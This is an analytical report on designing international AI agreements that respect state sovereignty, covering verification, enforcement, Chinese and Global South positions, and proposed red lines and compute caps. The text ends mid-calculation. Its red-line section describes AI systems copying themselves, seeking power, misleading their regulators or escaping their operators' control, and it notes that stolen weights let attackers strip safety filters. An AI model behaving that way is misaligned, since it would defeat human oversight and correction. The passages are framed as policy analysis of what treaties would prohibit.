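# Sovereignty-respecting designs for international AI cooperation

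## What sovereignty means in a treaty, and what counts as enforceable restraint

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept common rules for how they and the companies on their territory develop or use the technology. Proposals range from joint statements of principle to a world body with power over national AI programmes. Sovereignty-respecting designs lie between these. They leave each state the power to make and apply law, and try to secure compliance through a narrow list of forbidden acts, national regulators working to a shared standard, optional add-on treaties, rights of exit, mutual inspection, and the threat of losing trade or computer chips. Whether such an agreement can stop a state from doing what it promised not to do depends a good deal on how "sovereignty" and "stop" are defined.

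Sovereignty-respecting designs are in demand mainly because the United States, the leading AI power, rejects global oversight. In September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reported the American position a day later. President Trump repeated it to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*). "SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI. China and many developing states also have reasons to resist rules written elsewhere. China's doctrine of cyber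 sovereignty leaves the governance of networks, data and digital technology to each state on its own territory, and *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) describes many developing states as increasingly asserting sovereignty over AI.

The American sentence contains two objections, one to *globalist* regulation, meaning control from outside, and one to "anything" that would stifle the technology. Read literally, the second would rule out even a limit that the United States negotiated, wrote and enforced itself. A design that keeps authority with states addresses only the first. There is some sign that the second objection is less strict than its wording. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although the US-funded broadcaster VOA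 notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

### The technology a treaty would limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train it by passing a very large body of text and other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Training runs in large data centres on AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (about a fragment of a word) in the training data, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute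 above which legal rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and attaches extra duties to such models. Few organisations can afford training on this scale. Most of them are American and most of the rest are Chinese, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the bulk of the most advanced chips. An agreement that bound only the United States, China and a few chip-making states would therefore cover most frontier training, at least as long as the most capable models need such large amounts of compute.

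### Four things called sovereignty

Governments that defend their sovereignty against an AI treaty may be defending different things. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four kinds of sovereignty. One is international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states as an independent entity able to make agreements. Signing a treaty uses this kind of sovereignty without diminishing it. On Krasner's account, it is consistent with any agreement the state was not coerced into.

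Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, means that a state excludes outside authority from its territory, in law and in fact. It is protected by the norm of non-interference, which bars other states and international bodies from intervening in a state's internal affairs. Critics who call a policy "globalist" are objecting to the loss of this kind of sovereignty. An international agency that could forbid a company in California from releasing a model would breach Vattelian sovereignty even if the United States had freely created the agency.

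The remaining two kinds of sovereignty concern control at least as much as legal right. Domestic sovereignty covers the authority structures inside a state and their ability to regulate what people there do. A government that cannot tell what its own AI companies are training has weak domestic sovereignty, whatever powers its constitution grants. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, which in Krasner's list includes goods, capital, people, ideas and disease. AI belongs on that list too, because a finished model is a file, and a state that has banned a dangerous system at home may be unable to keep out a copy, or an attack, from abroad.

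A state can have some kinds of sovereignty without others. Somalia in the late 1990s could barely regulate its own borders, yet no outside power was running its institutions. The Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe had full recognition but little autonomy. The member states of the European Union used their legal sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give up some of their Vattelian sovereignty to a common court and a common monetary authority. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and an AI treaty gives up some of these goods in exchange for others. If two rivals agree to cap the training compute of their models and admit each other's inspectors, each gives up some freedom of decision and some of its power to keep outsiders off its territory. Each also has to learn what its own data centres are doing, which strengthens domestic control,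 and gains some influence over a danger that would otherwise reach it from abroad without its consent. A government that considers only what it gives up will refuse the treaty, and may end up with less control over its own future than it would have had by joining.

Krasner's history also makes it hard to see any outside constraint as a break with an older, purer order. He finds breaches of autonomy in every major peace settlement from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in 1995. The principle of non-intervention dates only from the later eighteenth century. Weaker states in Latin America championed it in the nineteenth, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s.

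His distinction between conventions and contracts matters more for design. In a convention, such as a human rights accord, rulers accept scrutiny of their domestic conduct whatever other signatories do. In a contract, they compromise their own state's autonomy on condition that the others comply. The pair of rivals with a compute cap have a contract, so each has something it can withdraw if the other cheats. A party to a convention lacks that leverage because it gains little by mistreating its own citizens in response to mistreatment elsewhere.

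### What makes an agreement costly to sovereignty

A sovereignty cost is the control over its own decisions, territory or secrets that a state gives up by accepting an agreement. The standard explanation of why these costs differ between agreements comes from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who developed three scales with colleagues. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines these scales as obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the state, so that its conduct comes under the scrutiny of international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. For an AI agreement, monitoring and enforcement by an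 outside body are worth counting as delegation too.

"Hard" law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise Abbott and Snidal's argument in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, but it also restricts states in sensitive areas, so they bargain over it long and fiercely. Softening any one of the three lets states keep more sovereignty and makes agreement easier. States should therefore choose hard law where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would be tempting and damaging, and softer forms where facts are uncertain, the politics are charged or ratification at home is difficult. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because states would be tempted to cheat but the facts are uncertain and national pride is involved.

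Three imagined agreements show how the scales work. In the first, states declare that advanced AI should remain safe and under human control. In the second, two or more states bind themselves not to train models above a stated compute threshold, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. In the third, a world agency must license every frontier model before its developer may train or release it. The comparisons in the table come from examples that Abbott and colleagues place on their scales.

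| Imagined agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Nearest existing form | Main sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 | Some embarrassment if ignored |
| Mutual inspection treaty | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties | Freedom to train; access to sites; secrets |
| World licensing agency | High | Low at first | High | Early European competition law | Final say over national AI development |

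The middle row shows a limit of the scheme. Delegation measures how much authority a state hands to outsiders, but not how much they get to see. The inspection treaty scores low on delegation because no third party has authority, yet a defence ministry would probably consider it a significant concession, since it would let a rival's engineers into the country's most valuable computing sites. The ministry might well prefer a neutral agency's staff. For AI, exposing secrets may be a larger concession than handing over authority.

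The licensing agency scores low on precision because nobody can specify today which properties will make a model dangerous in five years. Abbott and colleagues observe that combining vague rules with a strong interpreter is a common and effective response to uncertainty. European competition law, for example, began with imprecise treaty articles that the courts, the Commission and the Council filled in over time. A design without delegation has no such interpreter, so either its rules must be precise from the start or the parties must renegotiate whenever the technology changes. A compute threshold that was sensible at signature may be irrelevant two years later. This problem has little to do with cheating, but it looks like the most serious drawback of leaving authority with states.

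### Signature, legal force and restraint

The three scales don't measure whether an agreement changes what anyone does. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude compliance and the stringency of the rules from their definition, so that researchers can ask separately whether legal form makes a difference. Shaffer and Pollack cite a related warning from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala: a state complies with a rule whenever its conduct matches the rule, even if the rule didn't influence that conduct. States can therefore comply perfectly with an undemanding treaty without changing what they do.

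The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in 2024, shows that a treaty can be legally binding without limiting which AI models are built. Rotenberg, whose organisation campaigned for it, calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI and counts 45 countries that have signed or ratified it. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but the treaty's duties bind a state only after ratification, and under President Trump the country has withdrawn from engagement with the convention. If it had ratified, it would be legally required to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights and that people harmed by them have remedies. An American company could still train a model of any size or capability without putting its government in breach.

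### The four tests

A limit is an enforceable restraint if it binds the actors able to do the harm, other parties detect breaches in time, violators lose more than they gain, and the limit survives a change of government. These tests are matters of degree, and few limits in any field fully pass all four. But a bad enough failure on one makes the limit unenforceable, however well the agreement does on the others.

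Coverage comes first because even the best rules don't bind a state that hasn't joined. A strict oversight body of the twenty countries that called for one in September 2026 would not restrain American frontier development. Coverage must also extend to companies, which train most frontier models. Treaties bind governments, so each government must be able and willing to bind its own companies.

The standard for detection has to be high. *Verification* means the processes that give one party more confidence that the other is keeping the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes as its main case an agreement between the United States and China, and assumes opponents who spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Timing matters as much as the odds of discovery,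 because a training run lasts weeks or months, and afterwards the forbidden model exists and can be copied. Inspectors who find the evidence a year later are too late to prevent the violation.

Detection does not deter by itself, and *Mechanisms to Verify* leaves enforcement out of its scope. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the chance that others catch it, and *L* the loss they then impose. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, cheating is worthwhile unless *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. In an invented example with a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of detection, the loss must exceed 250. If detection comes early enough to deny the state its gain as well, the loss only has to exceed 150. In reality, no government knows its *G*, and one that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power may put it so high that no penalty would be enough.

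Legal form can increase *L*. Guzman (2003) argues that making an agreement a formal treaty, providing for mandatory dispute settlement and setting up monitoring each increase the loss from a violation. Without a central authority, though, the other parties have to impose most of that loss. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states build reporting functions into their AI chips and use them to prove compliance to one another. In this version, the chips don't enforce penalties, so states that catch a violator retaliate by other means and probably stop complying themselves. The threat of retaliation is a deterrent between equals, but carrying it out also makes the world more dangerous for the retaliating state, so a rival may doubt that a small breach would trigger it.

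The American record matters most when judging durability. Rotenberg writes that the United States endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019, under Trump, and signed the Council of Europe convention under Biden; he judges that the present administration has in effect abandoned both. A partner that accepts burdensome limits in exchange for American ones has to ask whether the American limits will survive the next election. The obvious remedy is an agreement that is hard to leave, but that raises the sovereignty problem again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that governments' views of the risks and benefits of AI are likely to change faster than in other fields, so signatories will probably want a plausible way out, and that an agreement which preserves too little sovereignty makes violation more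 likely. An exit clause may keep a reluctant government in the agreement longer, but it also lets that government's successor end the restraint without violating the agreement.

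## What China and the Global South ask of an AI agreement

China and many states of the Global South, loosely the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, make two demands of any AI agreement. They want other governments to stay out of how they govern AI at home, and they want access to chips, models and skills. Diplomats often put both demands in one sentence, but meeting them would require very different things of the states that already have advanced AI. Those states could meet the first by doing nothing, but to meet the second they would have to sell or share something valuable on terms a poor country can afford. Neither demand is a refusal to accept limits on dangerous AI.

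### Cyber sovereignty in China's own texts

China's State Council set out the doctrine of cyber sovereignty in a 2010 white paper, *The Internet in China*. It declared that "within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that foreigners who use the network there must obey Chinese law. In the same paper, the State Council backed an international body under the United Nations (UN) to administer the internet. It objected to the existing address system because it was run from the United States and China had no equal say in it.

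President Xi Jinping gave the best-known statement of the doctrine in December 2015, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He derived it from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He said that countries have the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development", to regulate the internet in their own way, and to take part in its international governance as equals. He also said that no state should pursue cyber hegemony, interfere in another country's internal affairs, or support online activity that harms another country's national security. Most of this applies Vattelian sovereignty, the exclusion of outside authority, to networks. The claim to an equal voice in making common rules is separate, and it presupposes that common rules will exist.

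In October 2023 China applied the doctrine to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says that anyone supplying AI products to other countries should respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and that nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or intervene in another state's affairs. Much more strongly than the earlier texts, it also demands equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes barriers built through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had begun to restrict exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. China also supported talks within the UN about an international body to govern AI.

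The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the published text, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, treats the UN as the main channel for governance, and calls for shared infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang made the complaint about blockades more bluntly at the plan's launch, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

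The claim to govern at home barely changed over fifteen years, but the claim to a share of the technology grew. The two later texts also contain some safety policy. China wants AI to stay under human control, and it favours testing systems according to their risk and sharing information about threats. None of the four texts includes a proposal that any state, China included, stop training a particular kind of model. But an agreed limit on training would be consistent with the texts, provided that China had an equal part in writing it.

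### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main attempt to turn these principles into an institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The government proposed it in July 2025 and presented it as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, according to a report by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) on a June 2026 press conference. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the total was 38.

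The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. The fullest official account of the agreement, Sun and Zhou's Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), describes three lines of work. The organisation will give priority to building AI capacity through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research. It will match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage open-source development. It will also support the UN's role in governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to the list.

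None of these functions limits AI development or involves inspection. Sun and Zhou also report an official assurance that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with third parties. The agreement covers decision-making and membership, and members are to work by sovereign equality and consultation, but the official accounts do not give the voting rule. That omission matters less in an organisation for training courses and standards than it would in a body that could forbid something, though a host that supplies most of the money and technology may have considerable influence whatever the rule is.

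Ratification began on 6 November 2026, when the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first of the 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November, which instructs the foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026)). As of late November, the agreement's entry into force is unconfirmed. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says that both the agreement and the decree take effect on 26 November 2026. The site may have confused the two, since a decree published on the 18th could well take effect about a week later.

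WAICO could help with only one of the four tests of enforceable restraint, coverage, because China and Russia are both members. It sets no limits, so there are no breaches to detect or penalize. Members could add limits later, but they would have to persuade governments that joined on the promise of no unnecessary constraints.

### Non-interference and access in other states' texts

Other developing states make the same two demands, but with different emphasis. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, put more emphasis on access in its Havana declaration of September 2023. Its members rejected technological monopolies and said that states dominant in information technology should not use their position to contain the development of others. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 also puts more emphasis on access, with plans for data, computing infrastructure,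 skills and investment. The outside powers that worry African governments are often foreign companies that collect African data and sell back systems poorly suited to African languages.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) puts more weight on non-interference, which is one of its charter's principles. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary, so each member decides what to adopt and when. The guide covers access mainly through advice to governments on training workers and supporting start-ups.

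Brazil's position is clearest in the statement on AI governance that the BRICS group of emerging economies adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, with Brazil in the chair. The leaders affirmed each country's right to regulate AI within its own jurisdiction and asked for wider access to the technology and a central role for the UN. India used the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026, to promote a voluntary charter for spreading AI resources more widely, subject to national laws. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, also combines demands for sovereignty and access. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes its leaders as agreeing to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" and to support investment in members' AI projects on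 a voluntary basis.

States reached a similar settlement in August 2025, when UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), set the mandates of two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research. Their reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss, among other things, how to close gaps in AI capacity. Neither body can carry out inspections or make binding decisions, and neither covers military AI. The panel could still help with a later treaty, because if its members agree that a capability is dangerous, a government can accept a limit on it without appearing to defer to Washington or Beijing.

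The demand for access to AI technology can conflict with the demand for non-interference. A state that sells advanced chips will want to know where they go and what the buyer trains on them, and the buyer may see those questions as interference. A government that insists on complete privacy in its data centres therefore makes it harder for others to supply them.

### Where these states disagree

The states of the Global South do not negotiate as a single party, as their votes at the UN show. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution that called for wider access to AI for developing states and warned against a monopoly by a handful of companies and countries. It passed by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), so fewer than half of the 178 states that voted were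 in favour. China's resolution of July 2024, which also called for help for developing countries, had the support of 140 states. Some of the difference probably reflects feeling about Russia since its invasion of Ukraine, so the vote is a poor measure of how many states want access to AI. It does suggest that many of them dislike having the demand for access turned into a campaign against the West.

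They also differ on WAICO membership. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by Supercar Blondie, lists Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa among the first signatories but not India, although all four belong to BRICS. The list fits Reuters' regional counts. Including later signatories, at least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not among the published names. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no member of the Group of 7 or the European Union signed in July. The states outside WAICO are among those with the most to lose from choosing between Chinese and American suppliers.

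States divide differently again on military AI. Russia excluded military uses from its November resolution. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Many developing countries, including Brazil and Pakistan, want a binding treaty on such weapons, so they evidently think sovereignty is compatible with limits on what a state may build.

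These governments also don't all mean the same thing by sovereignty. Beijing includes the state's authority over what its citizens read and write online. When governments in Nairobi or Brasília speak of digital sovereignty, they are more often worried about depending on a few foreign firms. An agreement that restrained large AI companies would address that worry quite well but do little for Beijing's authority over online content.

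### The have and have-not grievance

Many governments judge any proposal to restrict a powerful technology by their experience of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

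Critics object that the duties of the have-nots are precise and inspected, while those of the haves are vague and mostly unchecked. A state also cannot earn a place among the haves, because membership depends on a date in the past. India has always refused to join the treaty for these reasons and went on to build its own weapons. China attacked the treaty as discriminatory for two decades before joining in 1992 as one of the five haves. Brazil joined in 1998 but still declines the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and its officials argue that the have-nots should not take on more duties while disarmament stalls. These objections have weakened the treaty on two of the four tests, because India's refusal to join reduces coverage and Brazil's refusal of the Protocol limits detection.

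An AI agreement could repeat the division without naming any classes, and India or Brazil would recognise it at once. Suppose the parties ban new training runs above a compute threshold after American and Chinese companies have already passed it. The rule applies to everyone, but the two leaders keep their existing models, with whatever economic and military advantage these bring, and a country that arrives later may never build an equivalent.

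An agreement between the United States and China alone might be enough for a few years, since the two account for most frontier training. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability tends to fall as methods improve, which puts it within reach of more states. A company facing strict limits at home can also rent or build data centres abroad, including in states that cannot train frontier models themselves. Those states would have little reason to enforce an agreement they resent.

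To avoid the grievance, the leaders would have to accept restraint themselves, with checks at least as intrusive as those they ask of others. If they kept models above the limit, they would also have to explain to the others who may use those models and when that privilege ends. They would need to offer specific amounts of access, such as hours of computing time, places on training programmes and the use of particular models, because the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" has proved hard to enforce. The other parties would also need a real vote when the limit changes. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but a seat would give a state little influence over a limit that was fixed before it joined.

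Generous access also carries a risk, because technology shared for peaceful purposes can be put to other uses. The standard example is India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. The problem is more acute with AI chips, because a chip that trains a medical model can also help train a forbidden one.

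Suppliers could keep the computers in their own territory and let foreign customers use them remotely. They could then watch for forbidden training and cut off any customer who attempted it. This would give many hospitals, universities and small firms most of what they need, but their governments would still depend on a foreign company and its government, a dependence they are trying to end. Data centres on their own soil would give these governments more independence, but a supplier would probably agree to them only with some form of inspection. It may be impossible to offer a lot of hardware with very little oversight.

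### Whether non-interference rules out inspection

China's record in other fields suggests that its attachment to non-interference would not necessarily keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared former chemical-weapons production facilities, and by its own count has since received several hundred inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspectors are international staff working on Chinese territory, often at commercial plants, so in legal terms China has accepted a good deal of delegation.

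The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any party that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection at any site. The accused state may not refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. During the negotiations, China argued for tighter restrictions on this procedure because it feared abuse, but it joined the convention with the procedure in place. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

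China has been more guarded about nuclear inspections. As a nuclear-weapon state, it has no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material is diverted to weapons. Under a voluntary agreement it concluded in 1988, China lists civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, but its version is narrower than the one for non-nuclear states, and neither agreement covers its weapons programme.

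These cases support the view that consent makes inspection compatible with sovereignty. A state that agrees to admit inspectors has used its right to make treaties, and it can specify where they go and what they see. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it endorsed verification under the treaty's provisions but opposed the abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage, to infringe its sovereignty. That distinction is awkward for an AI agreement, because a rival would want to supplement agreed inspections with its own intelligence. Most other developing states accept even more inspection than China does. As non-nuclear parties to the NPT, they admit IAEA inspectors to their civilian nuclear programmes, and nearly all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

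A less hopeful reading is that the doctrine mainly serves to protect the Communist Party's control at home. On this view, China tolerated chemical and nuclear inspections because they threatened nothing of political importance. An AI inspector, unlike one at a chemical plant, might learn how the state manages public opinion, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and training data, filters and logs contain evidence of how developers do so. Supporters of this reading can point to July 2021, when China rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. No treaty obliged China to accept those audits, but its refusal shows how Beijing may respond when outsiders ask for access during a political dispute without terms agreed beforehand.

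Both readings leave room for China to consent to inspections that only count chips and confirm that no training run exceeds a threshold, provided that American sites are open on equal terms, because such inspections reveal little about censorship. If inspectors need to question a model or read its training data, the second reading predicts refusal, while the first predicts a long negotiation over what they may see. The historical cases fit the first reading somewhat better as a matter of law. But none of them involved a technology that China considered decisive for its economy, armed forces and internal security all at once, so they are weak evidence either way on the question that matters most for AI.

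## Limiting an agreement to catastrophic risks

Several proposals limit an AI agreement to catastrophic risks, those that could kill very large numbers of people or leave humanity unable to recover. They do so because a government that refuses to let foreigners see how it manages public opinion might still let them check that nobody on its territory is building a system that could cause mass deaths. The parties would agree on a short list of forbidden acts, and each would keep its own law on speech, privacy, employment and everything else AI affects.

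The argument for this design has three premises:

1. An agreement on fewer subjects costs a state less sovereignty.
2. Catastrophic risks cross borders, so even rivals share an interest in avoiding them.
3. States can separate the activities that create these risks from ordinary AI.

If all three are true, a narrow agreement could win over governments that reject a general one and still restrain the conduct that matters most. The main difficulty is separating dangerous activities from ordinary ones. Where that is hard, states need broad controls to enforce even a narrow ban, and they lose much of the sovereignty that the narrow scope was meant to protect.

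### What the proposals forbid

Most proposals mention loss of control, help with biological or chemical weapons, and theft. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Help with weapons means that a model guides people through making a pathogen or nerve agent that they lack the training to make alone. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that attackers who stole a model's parameters, source code or training data could remove its safety filters and make it more dangerous. Even a government that trusts its own companies therefore has reason to care how well a rival's companies protect their models.

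One of the shorter lists comes from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), meetings of leading scientists from around the world. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto both signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement proposes five red lines, which are prohibitions that hold in all circumstances. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help. None should act to unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The ban on deception protects the tests used to check the other four. Some of the wording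 would be hard for an inspector to apply, since nobody has a measure of "unduly".

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it when it launched in September 2025, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and the number has since passed 300. The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing any of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples of forbidden AI behaviour resemble the IDAIS list. Their examples of forbidden uses include launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans without disclosure, and generating child sexual abuse material.

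That longer list shows how a narrow agreement can widen before negotiations begin. Mass surveillance may be a grave wrong, but most of the harm falls inside the state that practises it, so the argument from cross-border risks doesn't apply. A ban with inspections would also expose to outsiders the part of domestic rule that Beijing guards most closely. The organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but it involves no inspections, so states risk little by agreeing to it.

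The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which makes them easier for states to accept but also suggests that they will demand little. In one of their best examples of an existing red line, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, neither government had planned otherwise, so a promise of this kind reassures a rival but restrains very little.

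### A trigger and a power to pause

Scholefield and her co-authors turn the list of dangers into a procedure, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold, decide how to count the compute, and revise the threshold as methods improve. The paper doesn't propose a number. The earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, so the institutes' decisions would almost entirely determine how many developers the treaty covers.

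A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to let public evaluators test the model during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

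The proposal's summary gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, while its detailed provisions make states responsible for carrying out the pause. This division is attractive to governments that dislike outside authority, but it doesn't settle what happens if the British institute considers an American model dangerous and the American institute does not. Each institute may have security clearance to examine only its own country's models, so the others would have to accept its results. If the home institute has the last word, the developer's state keeps its sovereignty, but its rivals must trust it to stop one of its own leading companies. If the network can overrule the home institute, the treaty delegates a lot of authority to the network.

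The trigger also depends on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to a bioweapon maker, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Righetti would prefer experiments that could persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can achieve.

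Much would then depend on whether developers must prove safety or the institutes must prove danger. An inconclusive test would stop the project in the first case and let it continue in the second. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but also that the duty to pause arises when they determine that it is unacceptable. Inconclusive results meet neither condition, and with so much money and military advantage at stake, most disputes would probably be about them.

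### MIRI's draft: a narrow aim with a wide reach

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, set out most of the mechanisms that a strict agreement would need in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Their draft's only purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This purpose is very narrow, but nobody can say in advance how much training would produce such a system, so they propose stopping well short of it.

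Under the draft, states ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need permission and monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would have an immediate effect, since Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties but does not ban training.

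A cap on training achieves little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, whether in one place or linked by a fast network, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The figure of 16 fits the training thresholds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits. If the chips spend half their capacity on useful work, 16 of them deliver

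16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

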